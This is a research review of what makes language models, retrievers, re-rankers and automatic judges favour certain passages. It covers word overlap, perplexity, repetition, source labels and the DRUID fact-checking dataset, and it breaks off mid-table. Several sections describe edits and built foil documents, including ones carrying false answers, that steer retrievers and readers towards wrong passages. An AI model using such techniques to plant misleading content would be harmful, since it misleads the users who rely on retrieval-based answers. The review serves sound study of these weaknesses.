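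A passage's win rate depends partly on which answer the model already tends to give. If a model tends to answer yes to a question, all the yes passages for that question will score well. The researchers therefore balanced the sample so that each answer to a question had as many convincing passages as unconvincing ones. For the three open models, each with 13 billion parameters, the balanced samples contained 242 passages (Llama 2 Chat), 334 (Vicuna 1.5) and 318 (WizardLM 1.2). There were 304 passages for Claude Instant but only 38 for GPT-4.

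When the models rated each passage's credibility from 1 to 5, the ratings had little relation to the win rates, so asking them directly, though simpler, didn't work.

### Which features went with a high win rate

Readability (measured with a formula closely related to Flesch reading ease) and the number of distinct words did not correlate with win rate in any of the five models. Perplexity and positive sentiment had small effects that varied between models. Llama 2, for example, slightly favoured low-perplexity passages.

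Similarity to the question mattered more. TAS-B scores similarity by comparing numerical representations of the question and the passage, and this score correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4. The length of the longest run of words that a passage shared with the question also correlated positively with win rate, but more weakly. Both results fit Tan and colleagues' finding that readers favoured the passage more similar to the question.

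The GPT-4 exception is weak evidence because it comes from only 38 passages. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, compared with 0.13 for Llama 2's 242 passages.

The TAS-B score also measures more than shared words. Retrieval models learn to find passages that are useful for answering a question, so a high score may mean that the passage addresses the question more directly. One ConflictingQA question asks whether coral snakes live in Africa. The yes passage says that Old World coral snakes are found in Africa, while the no passage lists places in the southern United States. The yes passage shares slightly more wording with the question, but a careful person would also choose it, because it is the only one that mentions Africa.

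### Editing the pages

To get closer to causes, Wan and colleagues edited the passages that supported the answer "yes" and measured how the win rates changed. Claude Instant made most of the edits. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the text.

The relevance edits raised win rates substantially more than the control did, while the style edits had neutral or negative effects. The paper charts these changes but gives no figures for them in the text, so their size is less clear than their direction. It does give the average length of the longest run of words that each edited passage shared with the question.

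| Edit | Type | Longest shared run | What the edit did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question prefix | Relevance | 6.89 | Announced that the text was about the question, and quoted it |
| Relevance rewrite | Relevance | 5.08 | Emphasized sentences that answered the question and added keywords |
| Single sentence | Relevance | 3.64 | Made the answer obvious |
| Keyword stuffing | Relevance | 2.47 | Added sentences containing related keywords |
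| More information | Style | 2.46 | Added six sentences with no bearing on the answer |
| Contact details | Style | 2.41 | Added an invented author's name and phone number |
| Scientific references | Style | 2.38 | Added references to scientific sources |
| Confident rewrite | Style | 2.17 | Made every sentence clear and unambiguous |
| Objective rewrite | Style | 2.15 | Made the tone more neutral |
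| Technical rewrite | Style | 1.97 | Used more technical language |

A name and phone number will rarely match anything in a question, so 2.41 is a reasonable estimate for the unedited passages.

### Shared wording or a more direct answer

Wan and colleagues' "relevance" could mean that a passage repeats the question's words or that it answers the question more plainly. The prefix, which quoted the question, is the best evidence that a model can favour a passage without getting a better answer from it. It raised win rates substantially without adding facts or supporting either side. But it also indicated that the passage was on topic, which could have raised win rates even in different words. None of the ten edits separated the two explanations by stating the topic without quoting the question.

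The single added sentence changed the page's content. For a question about whether producing bottled water uses more water than the bottle holds, Claude might add a sentence saying that it does. The reader no longer had to infer the page's position, and the run of words the page shared with the question grew much less than with the prefix. The relevance rewrite combined both changes, since its prompt called for more keywords and more emphasis on sentences that answered the question.

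Keyword stuffing is harder to classify. It barely changed the longest shared run, but that measure misses keywords scattered through a text. The edits therefore suggest that readers respond both to wording or topic labels and to plain answers, but they don't show how much each contributes.

The evidence that style matters little is also uneven. The three style rewrites reduced shared wording, which may have cancelled out any benefit from the new style. They could also weaken the argument by changing its content as well as its tone. In one published example of the objective rewrite, an excerpt about landline telephones shrinks from about 100 words to about 55. It no longer advises readers to check strange requests by landline, and a claim that landlines are "probably more secure than a cell phone" becomes a statement that they "may" be.

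Adding scientific references is a fairer test because it barely changed how much wording a page shared with the query. But Claude presumably made the references up, and the model reading them could not check them. The result shows that such citations did not make pages more convincing to a model, which is arguably a good thing, but it doesn't show that models ignore scientific evidence. The comparison with people is also indirect, since it relies on earlier studies of how people judge websites rather than on people judging these pages.

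### When a plain answer meets a strong memory

Wan and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied texts, and did not measure what the models would have answered without them. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a model favored its own answer before they contradicted that answer.

They asked each question in seven paraphrased forms, without any context, and grouped the answers that agreed. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, memory strength is

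S = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Seven matching answers give a score of 0, the maximum. If six agree and one differs, the score is about −0.41. If all seven differ, it is −1.95.

The researchers then supplied short evidence for a rival answer and let the model choose between its memory answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". For example, if the model answered from memory that a television season had 23 episodes, the evidence would be a single sentence saying it had 15. All six models tested chose the memory answer more often when their memory of it was stronger.

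When given one sentence that simply stated a rival answer, GPT-4 kept its answer from memory on 50.0% of the questions from Natural Questions, but on only 13.3% of those from PopQA, which has many lesser-known subjects. Such a sentence is about as direct as evidence can be and tends to reuse the question's words, but it did not reliably overcome a strong memory. This also qualifies Xie and colleagues' finding that models mostly gave up their own answers when a coherent passage contradicted them.

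Li and colleagues next varied how they presented the evidence. The table gives the share of Natural Questions answers that followed the context.

| Evidence | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 75.2% | 48.0% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| The same sentence three times | 72.8% | 80.9% | 88.2% | 76.1% |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 86.8% | 87.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
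| Three sentences with added details | 84.2% | 58.6% | 71.3% | 80.9% |

The last row covers slightly fewer questions because ChatGPT could not always write suitable detailed evidence. The table omits Llama 2 7B and 70B because they already followed a single sentence more than 92% of the time.

For GPT-4, the three-sentence versions ranged from 59% to 87%, so the number of sentences cannot explain the differences between them. Repeating a sentence tests the effect of form alone, because it adds length but no information. Repetition had a large effect on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2, but did not help on ChatGPT. Paraphrases also keep the claim the same, but each new wording may match more of the words in the question, so their advantage over exact repetition may partly reflect similarity. The detailed version adds facts. An invented date or episode title could make the rival answer more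 persuasive, or make a model with knowledge of the subject more likely to reject it.

### One argument reworded or several independent ones

Li and colleagues' paraphrases were single sentences. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether rewording works with whole passages on disputed questions, and compared it with adding independent sources. The paper's dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents from Google searches, about nine per question.

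Each model first answered without any documents. Naphade then added up to ten documents that opposed its answer and recorded whether and when the answer changed. In one condition the documents were different web texts, and in the other they were GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single text. The results below come from a random subset of 200 questions.

| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Average documents needed, distinct | Average documents needed, paraphrased |
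|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The averages in the last two columns include only cases in which the answer changed. Distinct documents changed answers sooner. With only one or two documents, Llama 3.1 changed its answer more often when they were distinct, but with more documents, it changed its answer more often when they were paraphrases. Naphade compares this with the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

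This result should be read with caution. The average question has only about 4.6 documents on each side, so many questions may have run out of distinct documents, while the paraphrases could continue to ten. Sampling error is also large. If each rate is based on 200 questions and the two conditions are treated as independent, the margin of error on a difference is about nine percentage points, and only Gemini's gap of 11.9 points clearly exceeds that. The gap is in the same direction for all four models, though.

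The paraphrases keep the argument roughly constant, but a language model wrote them, while the distinct documents are raw web text. The comparison therefore varies style and the amount of information as well as repetition.

Paraphrases had less influence when the model started with one document on each side. In that setting, Llama 3.1 responded more to distinct evidence than to further paraphrases, although smaller models sometimes still favoured the paraphrases. Real searches on disputed questions often return both sides, so the first experiment probably overstates how much repetition matters in practice.

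Models were also poor at identifying which documents had influenced them. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 which document would matter most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, while guessing among nine documents would give about 11%.

### The same facts under different names

ConflictingQA and GroupQA both left out the source of each text. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) varied the source and almost nothing else. They used fictional people, places and organisations, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same subject, each labelled with an invented source. The tables differed in a single value, such as a person's nationality.

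The researchers measured preference by subtracting an answer's probability without the labels from its probability with them. If answer A has a probability of 50% without labels and 62% when its table is labeled as coming from a government agency and the rival table as coming from a social media user, the preference is 12 percentage points. They tested 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

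The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government sources and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

The table test isolates the effect of the source label far better than the web-page studies could, because the tables have the same format and equally plausible facts. But the label is also evidence, since knowing that a civil registry supplied a birth date is a reason to believe it. The finding is compatible with Wan and colleagues' null result for scientific references. The two pages in their test made different arguments, and these larger differences could easily have hidden a weak preference for authority, whereas the table test left only the label to decide by.

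Schuster and colleagues then set a government source against social media users in three ways:

| How the social media side appears | Average shift from the preference without a majority or repetition |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

With a single table, the models still preferred the government source even though two users now disagreed with it. When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media side, even when the same user had supplied both copies. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it.

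This is the clearest evidence of a surface effect in this group of studies, since the second copy adds no information. But the setting is narrow, because the models had to choose between two answer letters without reasoning first, and real search results rarely include exact copies of a table. The researchers did repeat the source comparison with a "Can't be answered" option. Most models seldom chose it, and 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

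Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When a government source faced a repeated table with no source, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model's ordinary preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

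## 2023 to 2025: fluency and word overlap in retrievers, re-rankers and automatic judges

A reader can use only the contexts it receives, and other programs usually choose them. A retriever searches the collection and returns the documents it scores as most relevant to the query. A re-ranker may then improve the order of a short list of them. Afterwards an automatic judge, a language model that grades text, may score the reader's answer. Much of the evidence that fluency works as a surface cue comes from these systems. In readers, Wan and colleagues found only small and inconsistent effects of perplexity, and no effect of readability.

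### Retrievers that favour model-written text

Most of the retrievers in this research are dense retrievers, which turn the query and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings. A document's relevance score is usually the dot product of its embedding and the query's, which is larger when the two point in similar directions. The retriever scores each document separately, so it never checks whether two documents contradict each other.

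In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that dense retrievers tend to rank model-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, which they called source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite human-written passages and put both versions into one collection. They then scored each ranking with NDCG, a standard measure that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top. They did this twice, counting only the human versions as relevant (H) and then only the model versions (L):

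Relative Δ = (H − L) ÷ ½(H + L) × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means that the retriever favours the model's versions. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the main results. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and documents, the retriever TAS-B scored 20.0 for human versions and 31.7 for model versions when only the top result counted, a Relative Δ of −45.3%. Over the top five results, the Relative Δ was −9.7%. The gap probably shrinks because both versions of a passage often appear in the top five, so the preference matters most when a system keeps very few documents.

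### Testing perplexity as the cause

Model-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked whether this explained its higher scores. They measured perplexity with BERT, an older language model that guesses hidden words from the words on both sides.

To vary perplexity, Llama 2 7B rewrote human-written documents at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Rewrites at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and relevance score was below −0.8 on all three test collections, which covered general web queries, COVID-19 research and scientific papers. But this correlation compares averages across temperatures, so it doesn't show how much a single document gains.

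The rewrites also had to keep the meaning of the originals. Three annotators compared 20 rewrites with their originals for each temperature and collection. In at least 95% of cases, the majority found the two equally relevant to the query.

Smaller differences in meaning could still affect both perplexity and relevance. Wang and colleagues therefore drew a causal graph, a diagram of the causes and effects they assumed. In it, a document's meaning affects its perplexity and its true relevance. Its authorship (human or model) affects only its perplexity. True relevance and perplexity both affect the retriever's score.

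If the graph is right, authorship can serve as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in perplexity that has no other route to the score. One regression predicts perplexity from authorship alone, and a second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Because authorship has only two values, the result comes down to a ratio:

effect of perplexity = difference in mean score ÷ difference in mean perplexity

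For TAS-B on the web queries, the documents a model rewrote at temperature 0 measured 0.44 lower in perplexity than the human versions. The estimated effect of perplexity on the score was −0.81 per unit, which implies that the rewritten documents scored about 0.36 higher than the human versions on average.

The effect was negative in 16 of the 18 combinations of six retrievers and three collections, and statistically significant in 10 of them. It was significant for only one retriever on the scientific papers. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak, but point out that even a small advantage can decide which of two near-identical documents ranks higher.

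The ratio counts the whole difference in score as an effect of perplexity, including any benefit from rewriting that makes a passage shorter or brings its wording closer to the query. Rewriting did shorten documents in at least some of Dai and colleagues' data, by about 13% on average in the version of Natural Questions that Xion and Nejdl used. The temperature experiment is less prone to this problem because a model wrote all the versions it compared.

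### An explanation and a correction

Developers usually build a dense retriever from a model such as BERT, which has already learned to guess hidden words, and train it further to match queries with documents. Wang and colleagues argue that the two tasks overlap. Their proof concerns gradients, which describe how a model's error changes as the numbers in an embedding change:

gradient of the retrieval error = K × gradient of the word-guessing error

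K multiplies each component by a positive number, so the two gradients have the same sign for each number in the embedding. A change that makes a document's words easier to guess therefore also tends to raise its relevance score.

The proof relies on strong assumptions: that the embeddings of a query and its relevant document point in the same direction, that the weights of the word-guessing layer have a convenient geometric form, and that retrieval training leaves the word-guessing ability intact. It also covers only retrievers that average the embeddings of all of a document's tokens, whereas many BERT-like models use the embedding of a single summary token. The proof shows how a preference for low perplexity could arise, but it doesn't establish that the preference arose this way in the retrievers tested.

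Wang and colleagues next tried to remove the preference by subtracting the estimated effect:

corrected score = original score − (effect of perplexity × document's perplexity)

Since the effect is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of high-perplexity documents. The researchers estimated the effect from 128 training examples for the web queries and used that estimate on all three collections. The table gives Relative Δ over the top three results, before and after the correction.

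| Retriever | Web queries | COVID-19 research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |

Every figure moved towards human-written text, often too far. On the scientific papers, where the retrievers had little preference to remove, three of these four then clearly favoured the human versions. Ranking quality usually fell by less than two points, though BERT lost almost eight points on the COVID-19 collection.

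The correction would probably have worked even if perplexity were not the cause. Human-written versions tend to have higher perplexity, so adding points for perplexity raises their scores.

Wang and colleagues also question whether the preference is always a fault. Rewritten documents may be more coherent and easier to read, and coherence may have some bearing on relevance. They worry that language models, unlike people, in effect write for low perplexity, so low perplexity becomes a less reliable sign of quality once models write much of the text. Their annotators judged relevance rather than writing quality, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the preference is due to better prose.

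### What retrievers learn from relevance labels

Two papers from 2026 trace source bias to the examples used in retrieval training. Xion and Nejdl compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a dataset in which people have labelled passages as relevant to queries. Before training, Contriever favoured human-written text, with a Relative Δ for the top result of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on Natural Questions. After training, it favoured machine-generated text, with values of −25.5% and −22.6%.

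The gradient explanation does not easily account for this. Contriever averages its token embeddings, as the proof assumes, and its earlier training also taught it to match related texts, so the theory seems to predict a preference for model-written text at that stage too.

Training on MS MARCO instead weakened the preference for model-written text in another retriever, E5, whose Relative Δ on SciFact went from −117.2% to −37.7%. But Xion and Nejdl's own training run also made E5 much less accurate on Natural Questions, so the comparison between Contriever's two released versions is more informative.

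They also tested whether the retriever gave the higher relevance score to the version with lower perplexity for each query, measuring perplexity through the retriever itself. Agreement was close to or below the 50% expected by chance. For the MS MARCO version of Contriever, it was 46.1% on SciFact. The perplexity figures may be noisy because the test attaches BERT's original word-guessing layer to a model that later training has changed, but the results don't support the idea that low perplexity drives the preference.

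*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that MS MARCO passages labelled as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Model-written passages differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever trained on these labels may also learn to favour model-written text.

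In a test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections, the five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured model-written text on all 14, though not always by a significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results. Lengthening the model-written passages changed the size of the preference but not its direction, so brevity alone does not explain it.

Huang and colleagues also trained BERT retrievers with different sets of irrelevant passages. One set contained passages that people had labelled as relevant to other queries, so the relevant and irrelevant examples had similar styles. With this set, the average preference for model-written text was 0.023, on a scale where 1 would mean that such text filled the top five places. The preference was 0.109 when the irrelevant examples came from a search of the wider collection. The less biased retriever also ranked documents less accurately, and the two sets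 may have differed in difficulty as well as style.

Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, perplexity had a correlation of only −0.033 to −0.021 with the relevance scores of the five label-trained retrievers, which corresponds to at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Topic presumably accounts for much more, and a cue this weak could still determine which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher. But low perplexity may simply accompany other features that the retrievers learned to score highly.

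### Judges and low-perplexity text

In studies of automatic judges, people have graded the same texts as the judges, which provides a comparison that most of the retriever experiments lack. If low-perplexity writing is simply better, people should rate it higher too.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings of summaries with those of experts. The summaries that GPT-4 gave the top score of 5 had lower average perplexity than those the experts gave a 5. The summaries it scored from 1 to 3 had higher average perplexity than those the experts scored low. GPT-4 therefore favoured predictable text more than the experts did, a tendency the researchers call familiarity bias.

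GPT-4 also tended to give lower ratings when the document being summarized had higher perplexity, but the experts' ratings showed no such correlation. This is harder to explain by the quality of the summaries, because if high-perplexity documents had led to worse summaries, the experts should have rated those summaries lower too.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports a similar pattern in judges that compare answers. Most of the models tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the models had written them. Models tend to assign low perplexity to their own output, so their apparent favouritism towards their own answers may partly be a preference for familiar text. The analysis left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexity values were unavailable. Judges may also favour long answers, which is a separate preference.

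### Word overlap in re-rankers

Developers pay more to run a re-ranker based on a language model than to run keyword matching because it should recognise a relevant passage even when the wording differs. *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these re-rankers with BM25, a keyword-matching method, on Natural Questions, biomedical questions from LitQA2 and fact-checking claims from DRUID. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o ranked a correct passage first 85% of the time, compared with 46% for BM25. On DRUID, the best re-rankers did so only 73% of the time, compared with 66% for BM25.

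To see where the re-rankers failed, the researchers calculated a separation score for each query:

D = highest BM25 score of any correct passage − highest BM25 score of any other passage

A negative D means some wrong passage matches the query's words better than every correct one. For example, one DRUID claim is that WikiLeaks published a list of "black money holders" in Swiss banks. A fragment that only mentions an attached list of black money holders shares several words with the claim but offers no evidence about it.

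The table shows how often BGE, an open re-ranker, put a correct passage first.

| Collection | Share of queries with D below −0.5 | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32% | 31% | 85% |
| LitQA2 | 31% | 47% | 92% |
| DRUID | 20% | 24% | 85% |

On DRUID's low-D queries, the six re-rankers' accuracy ranged from 10% to 34%. Each DRUID claim has about four passages, two of them correct on average, so a random choice would be correct about half the time across the whole collection. Accuracy this low suggests that word overlap led the re-rankers to choose the wrong passages, unless the low-D queries have far fewer correct passages than usual.

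The 61-point gap for BGE on DRUID probably overstates its reliance on overlap, because the low-D queries seem to have been harder in other ways too. Hagström and colleagues found that correct passages in the low-D groups often lacked context, such as the name of their subject. Adding page titles raised BGE's overall accuracy on Natural Questions from 68% to 76%. DRUID was also demanding because its creators had selected its passages with one of the six re-rankers, made by Cohere, so even the wrong passages had already scored as relevant with one language model.

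GPT-4o's score on DRUID also depended on the instructions. By default, GPT-4o received the claim as a search query, and a passage that repeats a claim is arguably relevant even if it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. When the researchers named the person who made the claim and asked whether the claim was accurate, the score rose from 73% to 83%.

### Short documents and exact names

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built documents that isolated particular cues. They started from Wikipedia text in which annotators had marked facts about named entities. For each of 250 queries, they found one sentence containing both the entity and the answer.

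The brevity test compared a document containing only the answer sentence with one containing the same sentence followed by more of the article. Retrievers scored the shorter document higher, although the answer was in the same position in both.

The test of exact names changed how a document referred to an entity, for example from "US" to "United States". When the query used the short name, retrievers gave higher scores to documents that also used it. The paired t-statistic was 14.37 for the MS MARCO version of Contriever and 16.62 for Dragon+. Dividing by the square root of the sample size, 250, gives average differences of about 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations, so the preference was large compared with its variation from query to query. These figures don't measure how many places a document would move in a real ranking.

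Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several cues in a foil, a document that looked relevant but did not contain the answer. For a query about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title twice and added that the game received mixed reviews. The competing document named Ubisoft as the publisher, but in the middle of unrelated text about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrieval models preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases. Real documents are rarely this extreme, so the result shows a weakness in the models but not how often ordinary searches fail.

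### From ranking to reading

Fayyaz and colleagues also gave models the same document, with unrelated text around the answer, as their only context. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, and the smaller GPT-4o mini answered 88.0%. The models may have answered some questions from memory, but the unrelated text did not prevent them from using the document.

A plausible reason for the difference is that most dense retrievers compress a whole document into one embedding, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant part, while a reader can process the answer sentence directly. This is probably not the whole explanation, because ColBERT, a retrieval model that keeps an embedding for every token, still chose the document with the answer only 7.6% of the time.

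A single model's preferences can also change with the task. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rated model-written paraphrases, which had lower perplexity, above the human originals, but did not favour them when answering questions. A judge's preference for fluent text therefore doesn't necessarily predict which contexts a reader model will use.

The evidence is stronger for word overlap than for fluency. GPT-4o, which can also serve as a reader, did badly as a re-ranker when wrong passages matched the query more closely than correct ones. Tan et al. and Wan et al. observed related patterns in readers, although in their experiments the passage more similar to the query often gave a plainer answer too.

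### When retriever and reader share a preference

A retriever and a reader that both favour overlap could make more mistakes together than either would alone. This is an inference, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose 100 queries each have one correct passage and one false passage, and the false one always overlaps more with the query. Suppose also that when both passages reach the reader, it follows overlap on 60 queries, getting those wrong, and answers the other 40 correctly.

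Suppose the retriever also favours overlap and drops the correct passage on 30 queries. The reader then receives only the false passage on those queries, and if it answers from that passage, it gets all 30 wrong. On the remaining 70, it still chooses the false passage because of overlap 60% of the time, which adds 42 errors for a total of 72. A reader that ignored overlap would have made only the 30 errors caused by the missing passages.

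The total of 72 assumes that the retriever and the reader fail independently. If the retriever drops correct passages mainly on queries where the reader would have chosen wrongly anyway, the total could be as low as 60. It could also be higher than 72, because a retriever normally lists the passage it scores highest first. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT followed the passage that contradicted its memory more often when that passage came first.

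Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a false answer to each foil, and five of the six retrievers they tested always ranked the result above the document with the correct answer. Giving these false documents to GPT-4o models reduced accuracy by as much as 34% compared with giving them no document. This shows that a retriever's preference can make the reader's answers worse. But each reader was given only one document at a time, so the experiment could not show whether the reader had the same preference or how much further that would reduce accuracy.

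## 2025: weaker correlations with evidence retrieved from the web

Much of the evidence that language models are more likely to use text resembling the query comes from passages that researchers wrote, edited or paired so that they would disagree. In a paper posted in December 2024 and published at the ACL conference in July 2025, Hagström and colleagues tested whether surface cues matter as much when the passages come from an ordinary web search. On their dataset, DRUID, single features such as length, word overlap and perplexity correlated only weakly with context use. The kind of website a passage came from predicted context use better.

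### Doubts about constructed conflicts

A researcher who creates both of the conflicting passages can control how they differ, but may leave out most of what makes search results hard to use. Hagström and colleagues made this criticism of two popular datasets.

In the paper's version of CounterFact, each false claim has two pieces of evidence. The supporting piece repeats the claim word for word, and the refuting piece is the true sentence that the claim was based on. For example, one claim puts the headquarters of the Danish Outdoor Council in Perth, and the refuting evidence is the same sentence with "Copenhagen" in place of "Perth". Evidence that only repeats a claim gives no reason to believe it, so it may be reasonable for a model to ignore such evidence.

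Xie and colleagues built ConflictQA from a model's own answers and passages supporting rival ones. It looks more like real text, but one passage answers its question more directly than web pages usually do. That passage, meant to refute the claim that Dmitri Shostakovich composed *The Nose*, begins "Michael Figgis is indeed the composer of The Nose."

Hagström and colleagues also had to infer from ConflictQA's construction whether each passage supported its claim, and two of their published examples suggest that these inferred labels can be wrong. In one, the claim is that Canada's women's field hockey team plays field hockey. The "refuting" passage says the team also plays football, which doesn't contradict the claim. In the other, the claim is that Domašov is in the Czech Republic, and the "supporting" passage is a list of countries where a religious organisation has communities. The researchers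 chose both examples because the models had used the evidence poorly, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

### How DRUID was built

DRUID stands for "Dataset of Retrieved Unreliable, Insufficient and Difficult-to-understand contexts". Most of its 1,329 claims come from six fact-checking sources covering subjects such as science and politics in the United States, India, Sri Lanka and Northern Ireland. The other 224 come from a collection of territorial disputes. The researchers aimed for an even mix of true, false and half-true claims. They also aimed for an even mix of claims from before and after 2023, so that the models would not have seen all of them in training. They left out claims that mentioned a photo or video.

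The first piece of evidence for a claim was normally the fact-checker's own summary. A program found the rest:

1. It searched for the claim on Google and Bing and took the top 20 results from each.
2. It split the pages into paragraphs of up to 200 words, and a re-ranker made by Cohere scored each paragraph against the claim.
3. It chose the four pages with the highest-scoring paragraphs, adjusting the choice so that at least two pieces of evidence dated from before the claim.
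4. It joined up to three of the best paragraphs from each page into a passage of no more than 300 words.

The program also removed sentences that nearly duplicated the claim, because the re-ranker otherwise tended to choose passages that mostly just repeated it.

Two crowdworkers then labelled each of the 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. They judged whether the evidence was relevant and, if so, whether it supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient to settle it. Their agreement was 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.50 for claims from a Northern Irish site to 0.80 for those from the Indian site Factly.

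Of the 5,399 relevant passages, 1,760 refuted the claim, 909 supported it and 2,730 were insufficient. One insufficient passage concerns the claim that Sapodilla Cay is a territory of Guatemala. It describes a court case in which Belize asserts sovereignty over the islands against Honduras, and mentions that Guatemala claims them too. The passage is relevant but doesn't settle who owns them. CounterFact and ConflictQA have no category for insufficient passages, which make up about half of the relevant passages in DRUID.

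### Longer passages and fewer conflicts with memory

The table gives averages for the three datasets, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

| Feature | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence length (characters) | 45 ± 12 | 570 ± 159 | 745 ± 406 |
| Jaccard similarity to the claim | 0.89 ± 0.12 | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.08 |
| Share of claim words present | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 0.66 ± 0.26 |
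| Share of claim entities present | 0.75 ± 0.27 | 0.69 ± 0.36 | 0.56 ± 0.40 |
| Flesch reading ease | 61.7 ± 22.5 | 56.3 ± 12.0 | 53.5 ± 16.6 |
| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B | 172.9 ± 537.6 | 7.6 ± 5.0 | 16.1 ± 43.8 |
| Contains hedge words | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |

DRUID's passages are longer on average than ConflictQA's and vary much more in length. They also omit more of the claim's words and names, and they are more than twice as likely to contain a hedge word, such as "may". The two datasets' average readability scores differ by less than three Flesch points, which is far smaller than the spread within either dataset.

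Conflicts with the model's memory are also less common in DRUID. In the two constructed datasets, every claim has one supporting and one refuting passage. If a model initially answers that the claim is true or false, exactly one passage contradicts it, so the conflict rate is 50% by design. In DRUID, 58% of the supporting passages but only 7% of the refuting ones contradicted Llama 3.1 8B's initial answer. Overall, about 24% of the passages with a clear stance contradicted it, or 12% of all the relevant passages.

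### Measuring context use with ACU

Hagström and colleagues wanted a score that would count only changes in the direction the evidence supported and depend less on how sure the model was beforehand. Their measure, accumulated context usage (ACU), compares a model's probabilities for three answers ("True", "False" and "None") with and without the evidence.

The calculation first rescales the change in each probability as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

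if the probability rises: (new − old) ÷ (1 − old)

if the probability falls: (new − old) ÷ old

It then gives each change a sign. For refuting evidence, a rise in "False" counts in favour of context use, while rises in "True" and "None" count against it. ACU is the average of the three signed changes and ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model reads a passage that refutes a claim, and its probabilities change as follows:

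| Answer | Without evidence | With evidence | Rescaled change | Contribution to ACU before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| False | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.93, and dividing by three gives an ACU of 0.31. A negative score means that, overall, the probabilities moved away from what the evidence supported, which the researchers call context-repulsion.

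When probabilities are very small, the rescaling gives a fall much more weight than an equal rise. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as only 0.02, because it is a small part of the possible increase, while a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as −0.5, because it is half of the possible decrease. A tiny drop in the probability of an already unlikely answer can therefore have a noticeable effect on ACU.

### Llama and Pythia on the three datasets

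The researchers tested two small open models, Pythia 6.9B from 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, giving them one passage at a time. The paper's tables list the sum of the three contributions, so the averages below are those sums divided by three.

| Model and evidence | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, supporting | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
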